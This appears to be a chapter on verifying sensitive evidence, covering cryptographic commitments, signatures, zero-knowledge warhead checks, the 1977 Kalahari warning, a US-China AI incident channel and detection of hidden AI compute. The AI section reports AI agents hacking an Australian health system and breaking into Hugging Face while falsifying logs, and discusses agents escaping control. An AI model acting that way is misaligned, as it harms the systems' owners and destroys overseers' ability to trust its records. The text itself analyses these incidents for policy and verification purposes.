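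A single commitment has to be opened all at once, which is awkward if only one page is safe to show. A hash tree solves this problem. For a file of four pages, the holder hashes each page with its own random number to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes these in pairs and hashes the two results together:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

The holder publishes only the root. To open page 3, it reveals that page, the page's random number, h₄ and the combined hash of pages 1 and 2. A checker can rebuild the root from these without learning what the other pages contain. The method also works for long files, since opening one page out of 1,024 takes only ten extra hashes.

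### A prediction under seal

Suppose country B has a 40-page file on a suspected nuclear plant in country A. On 1 March, B gives an inspectorate the root of the file's hash tree. On 20 March, inspectors visit the plant and find undeclared uranium behind a false wall. B then reveals page 12, which describes the wall and the uranium, and the inspectorate confirms that the page belongs to the file B committed to on 1 March.

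This proves that page 12 existed by 1 March, so B did not write it after hearing what the inspectors had found. B can keep the other 39 pages sealed, including any that would identify its informant.

But the seal does not show who wrote the page. B could say it is a copy of a memo from A's energy ministry when B's own analysts typed it. An agent who planted the uranium could also have predicted where it would be.

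B may also have left its failed predictions sealed. If each of the 40 pages makes an independent prediction with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Even if a genuine file were certain to contain a correct prediction, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15 (1 divided by 0.87). If B had named page 12 in advance as the page to check, the ratio could be as high as 20.

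The inspectorate should therefore ask B to state, when it seals the file, which pages make predictions about the plant. B should later open all of those pages, at least to an independent reviewer. The inspectorate should also record every commitment B makes. Otherwise, B could seal several contradictory files and open whichever turned out to be right.

### A treaty declaration in escrow

An inspected state can use the same method to protect its own secrets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applies it to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons, but American forces could also use the list to choose bombing targets if talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed.

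They lay a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. This gives 151,200 points, each with its own place in a hash tree. They expected North Korea to have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, but it would seal an entry for every point. Most entries would record that nothing was there, and nobody could tell these from the others while they were sealed.

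The first layer of each entry gives the facility's type, coordinates and status. It also contains a hash of a second layer, which might list the warheads and the amounts of plutonium and uranium, so North Korea could reveal the site first and the inventory just before an inspection. Each entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea sealed the entry after receiving the number. Publishing the root proves that North Korea sealed it no later than the publication date.

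If the United States suspected a site that North Korea had not yet revealed, it would send the coordinates and North Korea would open the entry for that location. If North Korea had declared the site there, both sides could plan an inspection for later. If it had not, inspectors would need to go and look. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of such a visit would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the beginning.

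That argument depends on American intelligence finding the omitted sites, since the hash tree cannot reveal that an entry is false. Asking about particular coordinates would also tell North Korea what the United States had noticed. North Korea might refuse the inspection, as it did in 1993. The escrow is more useful for preventing a state from changing its account than for finding what it has left out.

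The hash function could also fail. With a 256-bit hash, someone trying inputs blindly would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸, to find two with the same hash. But researchers found a shortcut for an older function, SHA-1, and produced two different PDF files with the same hash. A state that secretly knew such a shortcut could prepare two declarations and later reveal whichever suited it. To guard against this, each side could choose a hash function it trusts and the parties could combine the two, so that a cheat would have to break both.

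### Signed emails

A commitment shows when a document existed, and a digital signature shows whose key signed it. The signer computes the signature from the document's file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if the file is changed.

Many leaked emails carry a signature that their authors never knew about. The sender's mail server adds it under a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), to help the recipient's server filter out spam, and it stays in the mailbox for years. In *Ok Google* (2020), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes how journalists came to rely on these signatures. WikiLeaks displayed the result of a DKIM check beside each email that hackers had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2020 an expert could still check the signature on a Google email from 2015,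 because people had saved the old public key.

A valid signature is strong evidence that the server sent the message only if nobody else had the key. Virus Bulletin's *Weak cryptography keys allow others to add valid DKIM signatures* (2012) reports that a mathematician cracked Google's 512-bit key within 72 hours and put a valid google.com signature on a fake email. Google then moved to longer keys. Even with a strong key, someone could have broken into the account and written the message, or its real author could have lied.

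Signatures also prove little about the rest of a leak. Two experts examined a portable drive said to hold data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, a son of the former US president. According to the Star Tribune's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity*, they could verify 22,000 of nearly 129,000 emails, about 17%. They found no clear evidence of tampering, but careless handling had damaged files they needed to judge the drive as a whole. Bloomberg News (2025) tested thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. It strongly authenticated some and found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but it did find signs that someone had deleted emails, which signatures on the remaining emails cannot reveal.

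An insider may also be unable to hide her identity without making a leaked email unverifiable. A DKIM signature covers the message and most of its headers, so the check fails if she blacks out a recipient's name. If she leaves the names in and only six people received the email, the list could help expose her.

Green wants to end this use of DKIM because it helps blackmailers prove that stolen emails are real. He asks Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old email, so the signature would no longer prove that the email was real. In *DKIM* (2023), the blogger diziet announced a tool that replaces and publishes keys automatically. This would protect ordinary users but deprive inspectors of a good test. An inspectorate that receives a signed email should therefore publish a commitment to it immediately. If the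 server's owner releases the key a month later, the inspectorate can still prove that it had the signed email before outsiders could have used the key to forge it.

### One unnamed signer

An ordinary signature would identify an informant, but an unsigned message could come from anyone. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the ring signature to solve this problem. Its example is a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a story comes from inside the cabinet without revealing which member is talking.

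Every member of the ring needs a public key. Anyone can use a member's public key to turn a number *x* into another number *y*, but only the owner of the matching secret key can work backwards from *y* to *x*. The informant signs as follows:

1. She hashes her message and uses the result to set up an equation that contains one *y* for each member.
2. She picks a random *x* for every other member and computes each *y* with that member's public key.
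3. She solves the equation for the one missing *y*, which is her own.
4. She uses her secret key to find the *x* that produces it.

She publishes the message, the list of public keys, all the *x* values and a random starting value for the equation. A checker computes every *y* and confirms the equation holds. This shows that somebody on the list used a secret key, but her *x* looks as random as the others. She needs no help from the other members, who may not know she has used their public keys.

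If 400 engineers at an AI company have public keys in a staff directory, one of them could send a regulator a ring-signed report of an undeclared training run. The regulator would learn that the report came from someone with an engineer's key, but not whose key, so it could not reveal her name even under a court order. From the signature alone, the company would have a 1 in 400 chance of guessing who signed it.

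With a ring of six, that chance would be 1 in 6, and an employer willing to be unfair could dismiss all six. A long list of names may not help much. If only six of the 400 engineers had read the memo she leaked, the company would ignore the other 394. If four of those six were on holiday when she copied it, two suspects would remain. She could add people outside the company to the ring, but then she would no longer prove that she worked there. She also needs to send the report through a service that hides her internet address.

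A secret laboratory might not publish its employees' keys. *Crypto-Book* (2014) addresses a similar problem by giving people keys linked to their Facebook identities, so that a user can sign as an unnamed member of a group she has chosen. This would help a regulator only if the regulator knew that the profiles belonged to the laboratory's staff.

Rivest and colleagues designed ring signatures so that nobody can link two of them to the same person. This protects an informant who writes twice, but it also lets one employee send two reports and look like two witnesses. A regulator who receives two ring-signed tips from the same company should not assume they are independent.

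An intelligence service can also sign a document in a ring containing only itself and an inspectorate. The inspectorate then knows that the service signed it, because the inspectorate did not. But if the document leaks, the inspectorate cannot prove its origin to anyone else, since it could have produced the same signature. The service can therefore vouch for the document in private and still deny it in public, which may make it more willing to share, but less careful about what it shares.

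### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement can be about a physical object. Under a disarmament treaty, for example, inspectors would want to confirm that the warheads a state offers for dismantling are real, but the state could not let them learn the design. Engineers have built devices that measure a warhead and display only "valid" or "invalid", but the state might rig the electronics, or the inspectors might use them to spy.

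Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a method that used no electronic detectors. They fired neutrons at an object and used a row of seven glass tubes behind it to record how many got through. The tubes held a gel full of tiny liquid droplets, and a droplet hit by a fast neutron could turn into a visible bubble. The number of bubbles in each tube therefore depended on how much material stood in front of that tube.

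On their own, these counts would reveal the object's shape, so the owner first loads the tubes with the opposite pattern. Suppose an empty beam would make 1,200 bubbles in every tube, and the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 in one of them. Before the test, the owner secretly exposes that tube to neutrons until it has 500 bubbles. After the test, every tube has about 1,200, and the inspector sees only random noise around that number. If the object is different, some totals differ from 1,200 and reveal parts of its outline, so an owner who cheats may also give away secrets.

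The owner might try to load the tubes to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of tubes goes with which object, including a reference warhead that she trusts. If there are *n* objects, and a mismatched fake passes with probability β, a cheating owner escapes with a probability of at most:

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19%. Repeating the test lowers it further.

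The researchers used stacks of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes, covered by a metal hood, as stand-ins for warheads. They tested an object identical to the reference and four fakes, adding up ten exposures for each. The P-value in the table is the probability that an identical object would produce counts at least as far from the flat line as those measured.

| Object under the hood | P-value |
|---|---|
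| Identical to the reference | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The identical object passed easily, and the inspector would have caught the first three fakes. The last fake was harder to distinguish, and an inspector who rejected only objects with a P-value below 0.01 would have accepted it. The researchers suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small differences. They used one neutron energy, viewed the objects from one side and tested no nuclear material. The experiment therefore shows that the principle works, but not how well it would detect a skilfully made fake warhead.

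The method also needs that first genuine warhead. Inspectors might get one by choosing a missile already in service and taking a warhead from it. If the owner substituted a fake for this reference warhead, every matching fake would pass.

### Warhead passports

Inspectors also need to know where warheads are between visits. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes giving each warhead a "passport", a sealed record of its movements, repairs and eventual dismantling. The warhead's owner adds an entry for each event and sends the other country a commitment to it. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so the owner cannot change earlier entries without being detected.

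The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry obeys the treaty's rules, for instance that a journey took a permitted length of time. The other country can check the proof without learning where the warhead went. If a blizzard delays a Russian train beyond the limit, Russia cannot produce the usual proof and has to report an exception and explain it. At agreed intervals, each side can ask the other to open parts of old entries. Russia might learn, for example, that one entry recorded maintenance in Texas, and which earlier entry concerned the same warhead.

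A prototype uses both an American and a Russian hash function because neither government trusts the other's choice. In tests, generating each proof took about 33 minutes, after more than four minutes of preparation, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds, so computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any such system relies on accurate data, which they would take from the databases the two countries already use to manage their warheads. They argue that both countries have good reason to keep these databases accurate, since losing track of a warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose a false set of records. Their argument is a good reason to expect few accidental errors, but it is less reassuring about deliberate omissions, because a warhead without a passport has no entry that could fail a check. Perry and Zhukov accept that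 countries would still need inspections and other monitoring.

In all the methods so far, mathematics can link a claim to data, but something trusted has to link the data to the world. In the warhead experiment, that was the reference warhead. For B's sealed file, it was the inspectors' visit to the plant.

### Proofs of place and time

Physics can sometimes provide part of that link. Suppose two stations stand 600 kilometres apart and a device is supposedly halfway between them. Each station sends it half a question, timed so that both halves reach the midpoint together. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so both stations should receive the answer two milliseconds after they sent their halves. If the device is 30 kilometres closer to one station, its answer reaches the farther station 0.2 milliseconds late.

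Cheaters working together can defeat any such test that uses only ordinary signals, by placing a device near each station and sharing what the devices receive. Quantum signals make this harder because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Known quantum methods are secure only against cheaters who share a limited amount of entanglement, a quantum link between distant particles.

In *Private proofs of when and where* (2026), Girish, Gluch and colleagues add a way to keep the device's location secret. The device sends encrypted replies timed to fit every place it might be, so the stations cannot tell which reply is real. It commits to the encryption key at the start, so its owner can later reveal where it was, or prove only that it was outside a certain area at noon. They suggest using this to show that a weapon is not in Antarctica, where a treaty forbids nuclear weapons, or that an AI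 chip is in an American data centre.

The work is theoretical and assumes perfectly synchronised clocks and instant computation. The secrecy holds only if the stations follow the rules, because a dishonest station could aim a signal at one place and see whether anything answered. The proof shows only that at least one of a group of cooperating devices was at the stated place, so a company that had promised to keep its AI chips in one country could leave a small device there to answer the signals while the chips ran somewhere else.

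## Giving evidence to a rival state

In August 1977 the Soviet Union took evidence about South Africa to its main rival, the United States. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Jimmy Carter a warning, and Soviet diplomats said that South Africa was completing a nuclear weapon and had built an underground site in the Kalahari Desert to test it. The IAEA had no right to inspect the site, because South Africa had not signed the NPT.

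### From Moscow to Pretoria

Washington first responded by asking for details. On 10 August Warren Christopher (1977), in *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, sent the White House a State Department draft of Carter's reply. It requested the "geographic coordinates, size, configuration, and exact nature of the facility". The archive that holds the draft presumes the Americans wanted to aim their reconnaissance satellites better. By asking, the Americans also suggested to Moscow that they had not found the site or were unsure which one the Soviets meant.

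American reconnaissance confirmed the existence of a suspicious site. The U.S. Department of State's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a secret cable sent to the embassy in Tokyo on 22 August, describes Washington's updated assessment. The United States already knew that South Africa had an enrichment plant outside international safeguards and was doing weapons-related research. It now thought that South Africa probably had a nuclear explosives programme and was "further along than we previously realized", but it saw no sign that a test was imminent.

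Moscow had its own interests in warning Washington. It gave similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany, and then TASS, the Soviet state news agency, accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop nuclear weapons. The timing suited Soviet propaganda, because a conference against apartheid was about to open in Lagos. Washington told the Soviets that it shared their concern about a test and began consulting the British, French, West Germans and Israelis, partly so that the governments TASS had accused could exchange what they knew.

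On 19 August the Americans explained the evidence to South Africa itself in Vance (1977), *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*. They wanted South Africa to promise that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would not carry out any kind of nuclear test. By 22 August they had received only "interim partial assurances".

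Carter discussed the site at a press conference the next day and announced that South Africa had given the assurances. The South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported home that he had also called on South Africa to accept international safeguards and stop trying to build an explosive device. No nuclear test followed in the Kalahari. Despite its assurances, South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled before admitting to them in 1993. The Soviet tip therefore helped to prevent a test but did not end the programme.

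The Tokyo cable is also a good example of sanitising. The department told the ambassador alone that it judged South Africa probably had an explosives programme. He was to tell Japanese officials only that an uninspected plant could put South Africa in a position to develop an explosive device. He was also to call South Africa's response on assurances "encouraging", without saying that the assurances were partial. Japan was friendly and might have had useful information from its trade with South Africa, but this briefing would have led its officials to think the problem smaller than Washington did.

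### Why Washington could use the tip

Washington could check the Soviet claim with its own satellites, so it did not have to trust Moscow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite can photograph 1,000 square kilometres of desert a day in enough detail to show a test shaft. Searching 100,000 square kilometres would take 100 days, but checking a set of coordinates would take one. Even if the Americans thought the claim had only a one in ten chance of being true, that chance of finding a nuclear test site would have justified a day's photography.

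Without such a check, even allies can mislead each other, as the CIA found when it relied on another service's summaries of Curveball's claims. A rival would have had much more reason for distrust and would have been right to reject similar summaries.

The Soviet Union also revealed little by sending the warning. Each superpower knew that the other had satellites, so naming a site in open desert did not have to expose a secret method or an informant. Because Moscow told Washington rather than Pretoria, South Africa did not immediately learn what the Soviets had seen. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, by contrast, the accused state could learn from the published American photographs what to hide better, and Vance's letter carried the same risk.

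Finally, at least in the short run, neither government wanted South Africa to test a bomb, although they disagreed about almost everything else in southern Africa. Accurate evidence about Israel would have achieved less if Moscow had brought it to Washington eight years earlier, because Nixon had agreed to keep Israel's weapons secret.

The accused almost never wants the same outcome as its accuser. When Vance wrote to Pretoria, the South Africans already knew about their own programme, so his evidence could only show them that it had become harder to deny. They could stop, hide the work better or give a false assurance, and Washington needed more intelligence to tell which they had chosen. Evidence alone is unlikely to change what an accused rival does, but sharing it makes sense if the accuser can also apply pressure or wants to give the rival a chance to explain.

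### The AI channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss how they might warn each other about AI. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that they held their first dialogue on the subject in September 2026 during trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the other. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the two sides wanted an emergency line for dangers such as AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaping control.

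Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, endorsed the idea at their summit in Washington later that month. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described much the same arrangement but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which it claimed both leaders had agreed to adopt. Both governments expected the next exchange in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

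Chinese negotiators seem to have understood how much remained to be settled. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, which had spoken to someone involved in the talks, set out an agenda for November. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then need rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if one side failed to report.

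Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Either side could use the channel to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. But he gave no starting date and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted.

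Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

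The promised November exchange was apparently separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 21 November, gave the date of the next dialogue as 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. By then, the two presidents had discussed AI again, but their officials had not yet held the session meant to work out the details.

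### Reporting an accident or making an accusation

Neither government has published anything suggesting that the channel is for accusing the other of having a secret AI programme. The official phrase "AI incidents" is vague enough to cover such an accusation, but the warnings Bessent described were about the sender's own models, whereas an accusation would be about the recipient's.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network. The United States has the records of what the agent was doing, and China can examine the affected computers. Both governments would probably like to prevent a crisis. Reporting the break-in may embarrass the American government, but it would not require exposing a spy.

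Suppose the United States believes China is training a dangerous model in a hidden data centre. Sharing its evidence with China could expose the source. China already knows whether the data centre exists, so it would learn mainly about American intelligence. China could easily deny the claim, and without a treaty the United States would have no right to send anyone to check.

The closest AI equivalent of the Kalahari warning would be a tip about a third party. China might learn that a company in a third country was secretly training a model to attack banks, and tell the United States where the company's computers were. The Americans could investigate for themselves, and both governments would have reason to stop the company. Neither government has said publicly that the channel is for such tips, although ordinary diplomats could pass them on, as they did in 1977.

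Reporting an accident could also expose a secret programme. If the agent that escaped came from an undisclosed military model, a full report would reveal to the rival that the model existed and some of what it could do. The government responsible would have a strong reason to keep quiet or to blame a less secret system. A rule requiring it to report accidents would therefore be hardest to enforce for the projects the other side most wanted to know about.

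### Proving that nobody ordered it

Anyone who honestly reports an accident still has to persuade the recipient that it was one. Britain's Channel 4 News reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian health system in June 2026. The company did not discover the breach until August and told the Australian government in September. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the agents "took actions we did not intend". Australia, an American ally, could accept that explanation, even if angrily, but China might not have accepted it if the agents had entered one of its ministries.

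Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Channel 4 News that each side needs a way to convince the other that its AI agents acted autonomously. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought distrust between the two countries would increase the danger, because neither would know whether a model had gone wrong or somebody had acted deliberately. Christopher LaRoche wrote, in an article that the Straits Times quotes, that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

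Saying "we did not order this" achieves almost nothing, because a guilty government would say it too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the victim initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If the responsible government would deny giving an order after 99% of accidents and 95% of deliberate attacks, its denial raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 51%.

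A warning is better evidence of an accident if it arrives before the victim notices anything, since an attacker rarely wants to alert its target. If governments send an early warning after 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, the warning multiplies the odds of an accident by 12, which raises a 50% probability to 92%. This is a good reason to have a fast channel.

The lack of an early warning then counts against an innocent government, lowering the probability of an accident from 50% to 30% with the same figures. Yet an innocent government may discover the accident too late to give an early warning, just as OpenAI could not have warned Australia in June about a breach it discovered in August. Attackers may also learn to send warnings as cover. If they sent one after 30% of deliberate attacks, an early warning would raise the probability of an accident to only 67%.

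The recipient will therefore want evidence of what the agent was told to do. The obvious source is the agent's log, which records its instructions, its reasoning and the commands it ran. The victim can compare the log with its own records. If both show the same login attempts at the same seconds, the log probably describes the right agent. But the accused country or its agent wrote the log, and either could have falsified it. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

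If an AI company gave an outside body a cryptographic commitment to its logs every hour, it could later prove that nobody had rewritten them after the victim complained. But each commitment would also cover any false entries that an agent had inserted during that hour. A record on a separate system that the agents cannot reach would be more convincing, although the recipient would still have to believe that the system was separate.

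Even a complete and accurate log may not settle who was responsible. A government could give the order in a conversation that never reached the agent's computer, then have someone set the agent an innocent-looking task likely to lead it to the target. It could also train the model in advance to attack certain systems. In either case, the log would contain no order to attack. The recipient would need to examine the model itself to look for such training, but no government is likely to give a rival the weights of one of its best models.

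An independent laboratory could instead run the model on the same task in a sealed copy of the network. If the model broke out in 20 of 100 runs, an accident would be easy to believe. If it never broke out, an accident would still be possible, because zero escapes in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At a true rate of one in 100,000, a company that runs the task a million times should expect about ten escapes, while a laboratory that runs it 100 times will almost certainly see none.

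The agent's targets provide some evidence outside the accused's control. An agent that has moved through a university, a shop and two companies in its own country looks less like a weapon than one that went straight to a rival's military network. The recipient may be able to confirm some of those victims independently. A patient attacker could add random victims as camouflage, but this would make discovery more likely and harm its own citizens.

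Even if all this evidence is good, it is also unclear what the recipient should conclude. A government that did not order the attack may still have known that a company's agents kept escaping and let the escapes continue. The first such incident may well be purely accidental, but by the fifth, the fact that nobody ordered it would be a weak excuse. A report should therefore explain what the government has done to stop the agents and prevent another escape, which the recipient can partly observe for itself.

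### Doubts about what the channel will carry

Most people who doubt that the channel will achieve much still think it has some use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it could help during periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Protecting that information is a serious problem, because a log that shows how an agent escaped may also reveal an unpatched software flaw, which the recipient could use to attack the sender or break into other countries' systems.

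The sender might send a short warning immediately and the full log after engineers have repaired the flaw. The warning would let the recipient protect its computers, and the log could later provide evidence about intent. But the recipient might have to decide how to respond to the attack before it had seen the log.

A government also must know about an accident before it can report it. Triolo believes both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by the Straits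 Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

Others doubt that the relationship can support much more. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so each side has reason to fear that the other will use safety talks to learn its secrets. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

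These doubts are stronger for secret programmes than for accidents that have already crossed a border. If a Chinese hospital's computers have failed, China will know that something is wrong even if Washington says nothing, and that silence may look like guilt. Washington then has a good reason to share at least enough to show that it has found and stopped the agent. It has no similar reason to disclose an escape that ended inside an American laboratory.

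Experts told VOA that the two countries could usefully start by exchanging information about recent incidents. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia would be easy to begin with because much about them is already public. Working through them could show officials what evidence they would want from each other in a crisis, but would not show whether either government would give a rival facts it had kept secret.

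## Checking a claim about a covert AI programme

If a government told a rival or an inspectorate that someone was secretly training a forbidden AI model, the recipient would need other evidence to check the claim. Training one requires a building, electricity, chips, purchases and skilled staff, and it produces code and a model. A secret nuclear weapons programme has a counterpart to each of these, but it also leaves radioactive traces, which have no equivalent in AI training.

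### What secret AI work leaves behind

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment, both of which satellites can photograph. A plant that enriches uranium with modern centrifuges can be fairly small and draw little power, which makes it harder to find this way than a large AI cluster.

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, and an AI inspectorate could do the same with chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that few companies could supply a secret cluster. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But inspectors can learn less about past use from a chip than from uranium, because enrichment changes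 uranium measurably, while a chip looks the same whether it has run a permitted chatbot or trained a forbidden model.

Buying chips leaves records, as buying centrifuge parts does. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so 10,000 would cost about $310 million. Few buyers could spend that much without banks, carriers and suppliers noticing. Smuggling leaves poorer records, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range too wide to help much in checking any particular claim.

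Researchers can reveal a covert programme when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. A similar halt would reveal less in AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

Code is like a bomb design in that one person can carry either out of a building. The finished model's behaviour is like a nuclear test, except that seismometers in other countries can record a test, while outsiders can observe a model only if its owner lets them use it. If the model is public, inspectors could check whether it performs better than the company's declared computing would explain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes such checks among 28 ways to verify a ban on some AI research.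 An unexplained improvement would be a reason to ask questions, but the company might have found better training data.

None of this replaces radioactive traces. Inspectors in Iran found particles of processed uranium many years after the work they were investigating, and North Korea's nuclear waste was inconsistent with its plutonium declaration. In both cases, nuclear work had left material that was hard to remove completely and whose composition showed what had been done. Computation leaves no such residue. Its heat soon disperses, and wear on a chip may show heavy use but not its purpose. The best evidence is files, such as logs and saved copies of the model, which the owner can delete or move abroad. An inspector who reaches an emptied building a month late may be able to estimate from its power lines and cooling pipes how much computing it could have housed, but not what anyone computed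 there.

### Counting the world's chips

A chip's owner is much easier to find than its location. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. But the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. Epoch was looking for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a wider search should locate more.

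Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Even so, a secret project could do a great deal with far fewer chips. The limit also holds only if known owners are honest about where their chips are. A company could put some of its openly purchased chips in a secret building, or its government could order it to. A sales record would lead an inspector to the right company, but she would still need a list of its sites and a count of the chips at each.

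New chips pose less of a problem. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

### How small a cluster can outsiders find?

Estimates of whether outsiders can detect a cluster usually depend on its size, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100 chip). The table combines judgements by Scher and colleagues and by Koopmanschap and Barten about clusters whose owners have not tried to hide them. The last column shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow for training a model.

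| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | Prospects of finding it without a tip | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Large power lines and substations | Very good | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of tall cooling towers | Probably good | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like a hospital's | Uncertain | 12 days |
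| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Poor | 117 days |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing unusual | Very poor | 2 years |

The times are based on each chip performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, half its maximum rate for 8-bit arithmetic. The power figures are based on one kilowatt per chip, excluding cooling.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten set the limit at the same size because of the cooling equipment. A cluster of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers normally found on much larger ones. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel, and one of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

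The evidence for this limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single test of a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the range that the imagined warehouse with 6,000 chips would fall into. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence services may do better than a public program.

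The limit will rise as chips improve. If a new chip does twice as much computing as an H100 for the same power, a 10-megawatt site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, and a site with 10,000 may escape notice.

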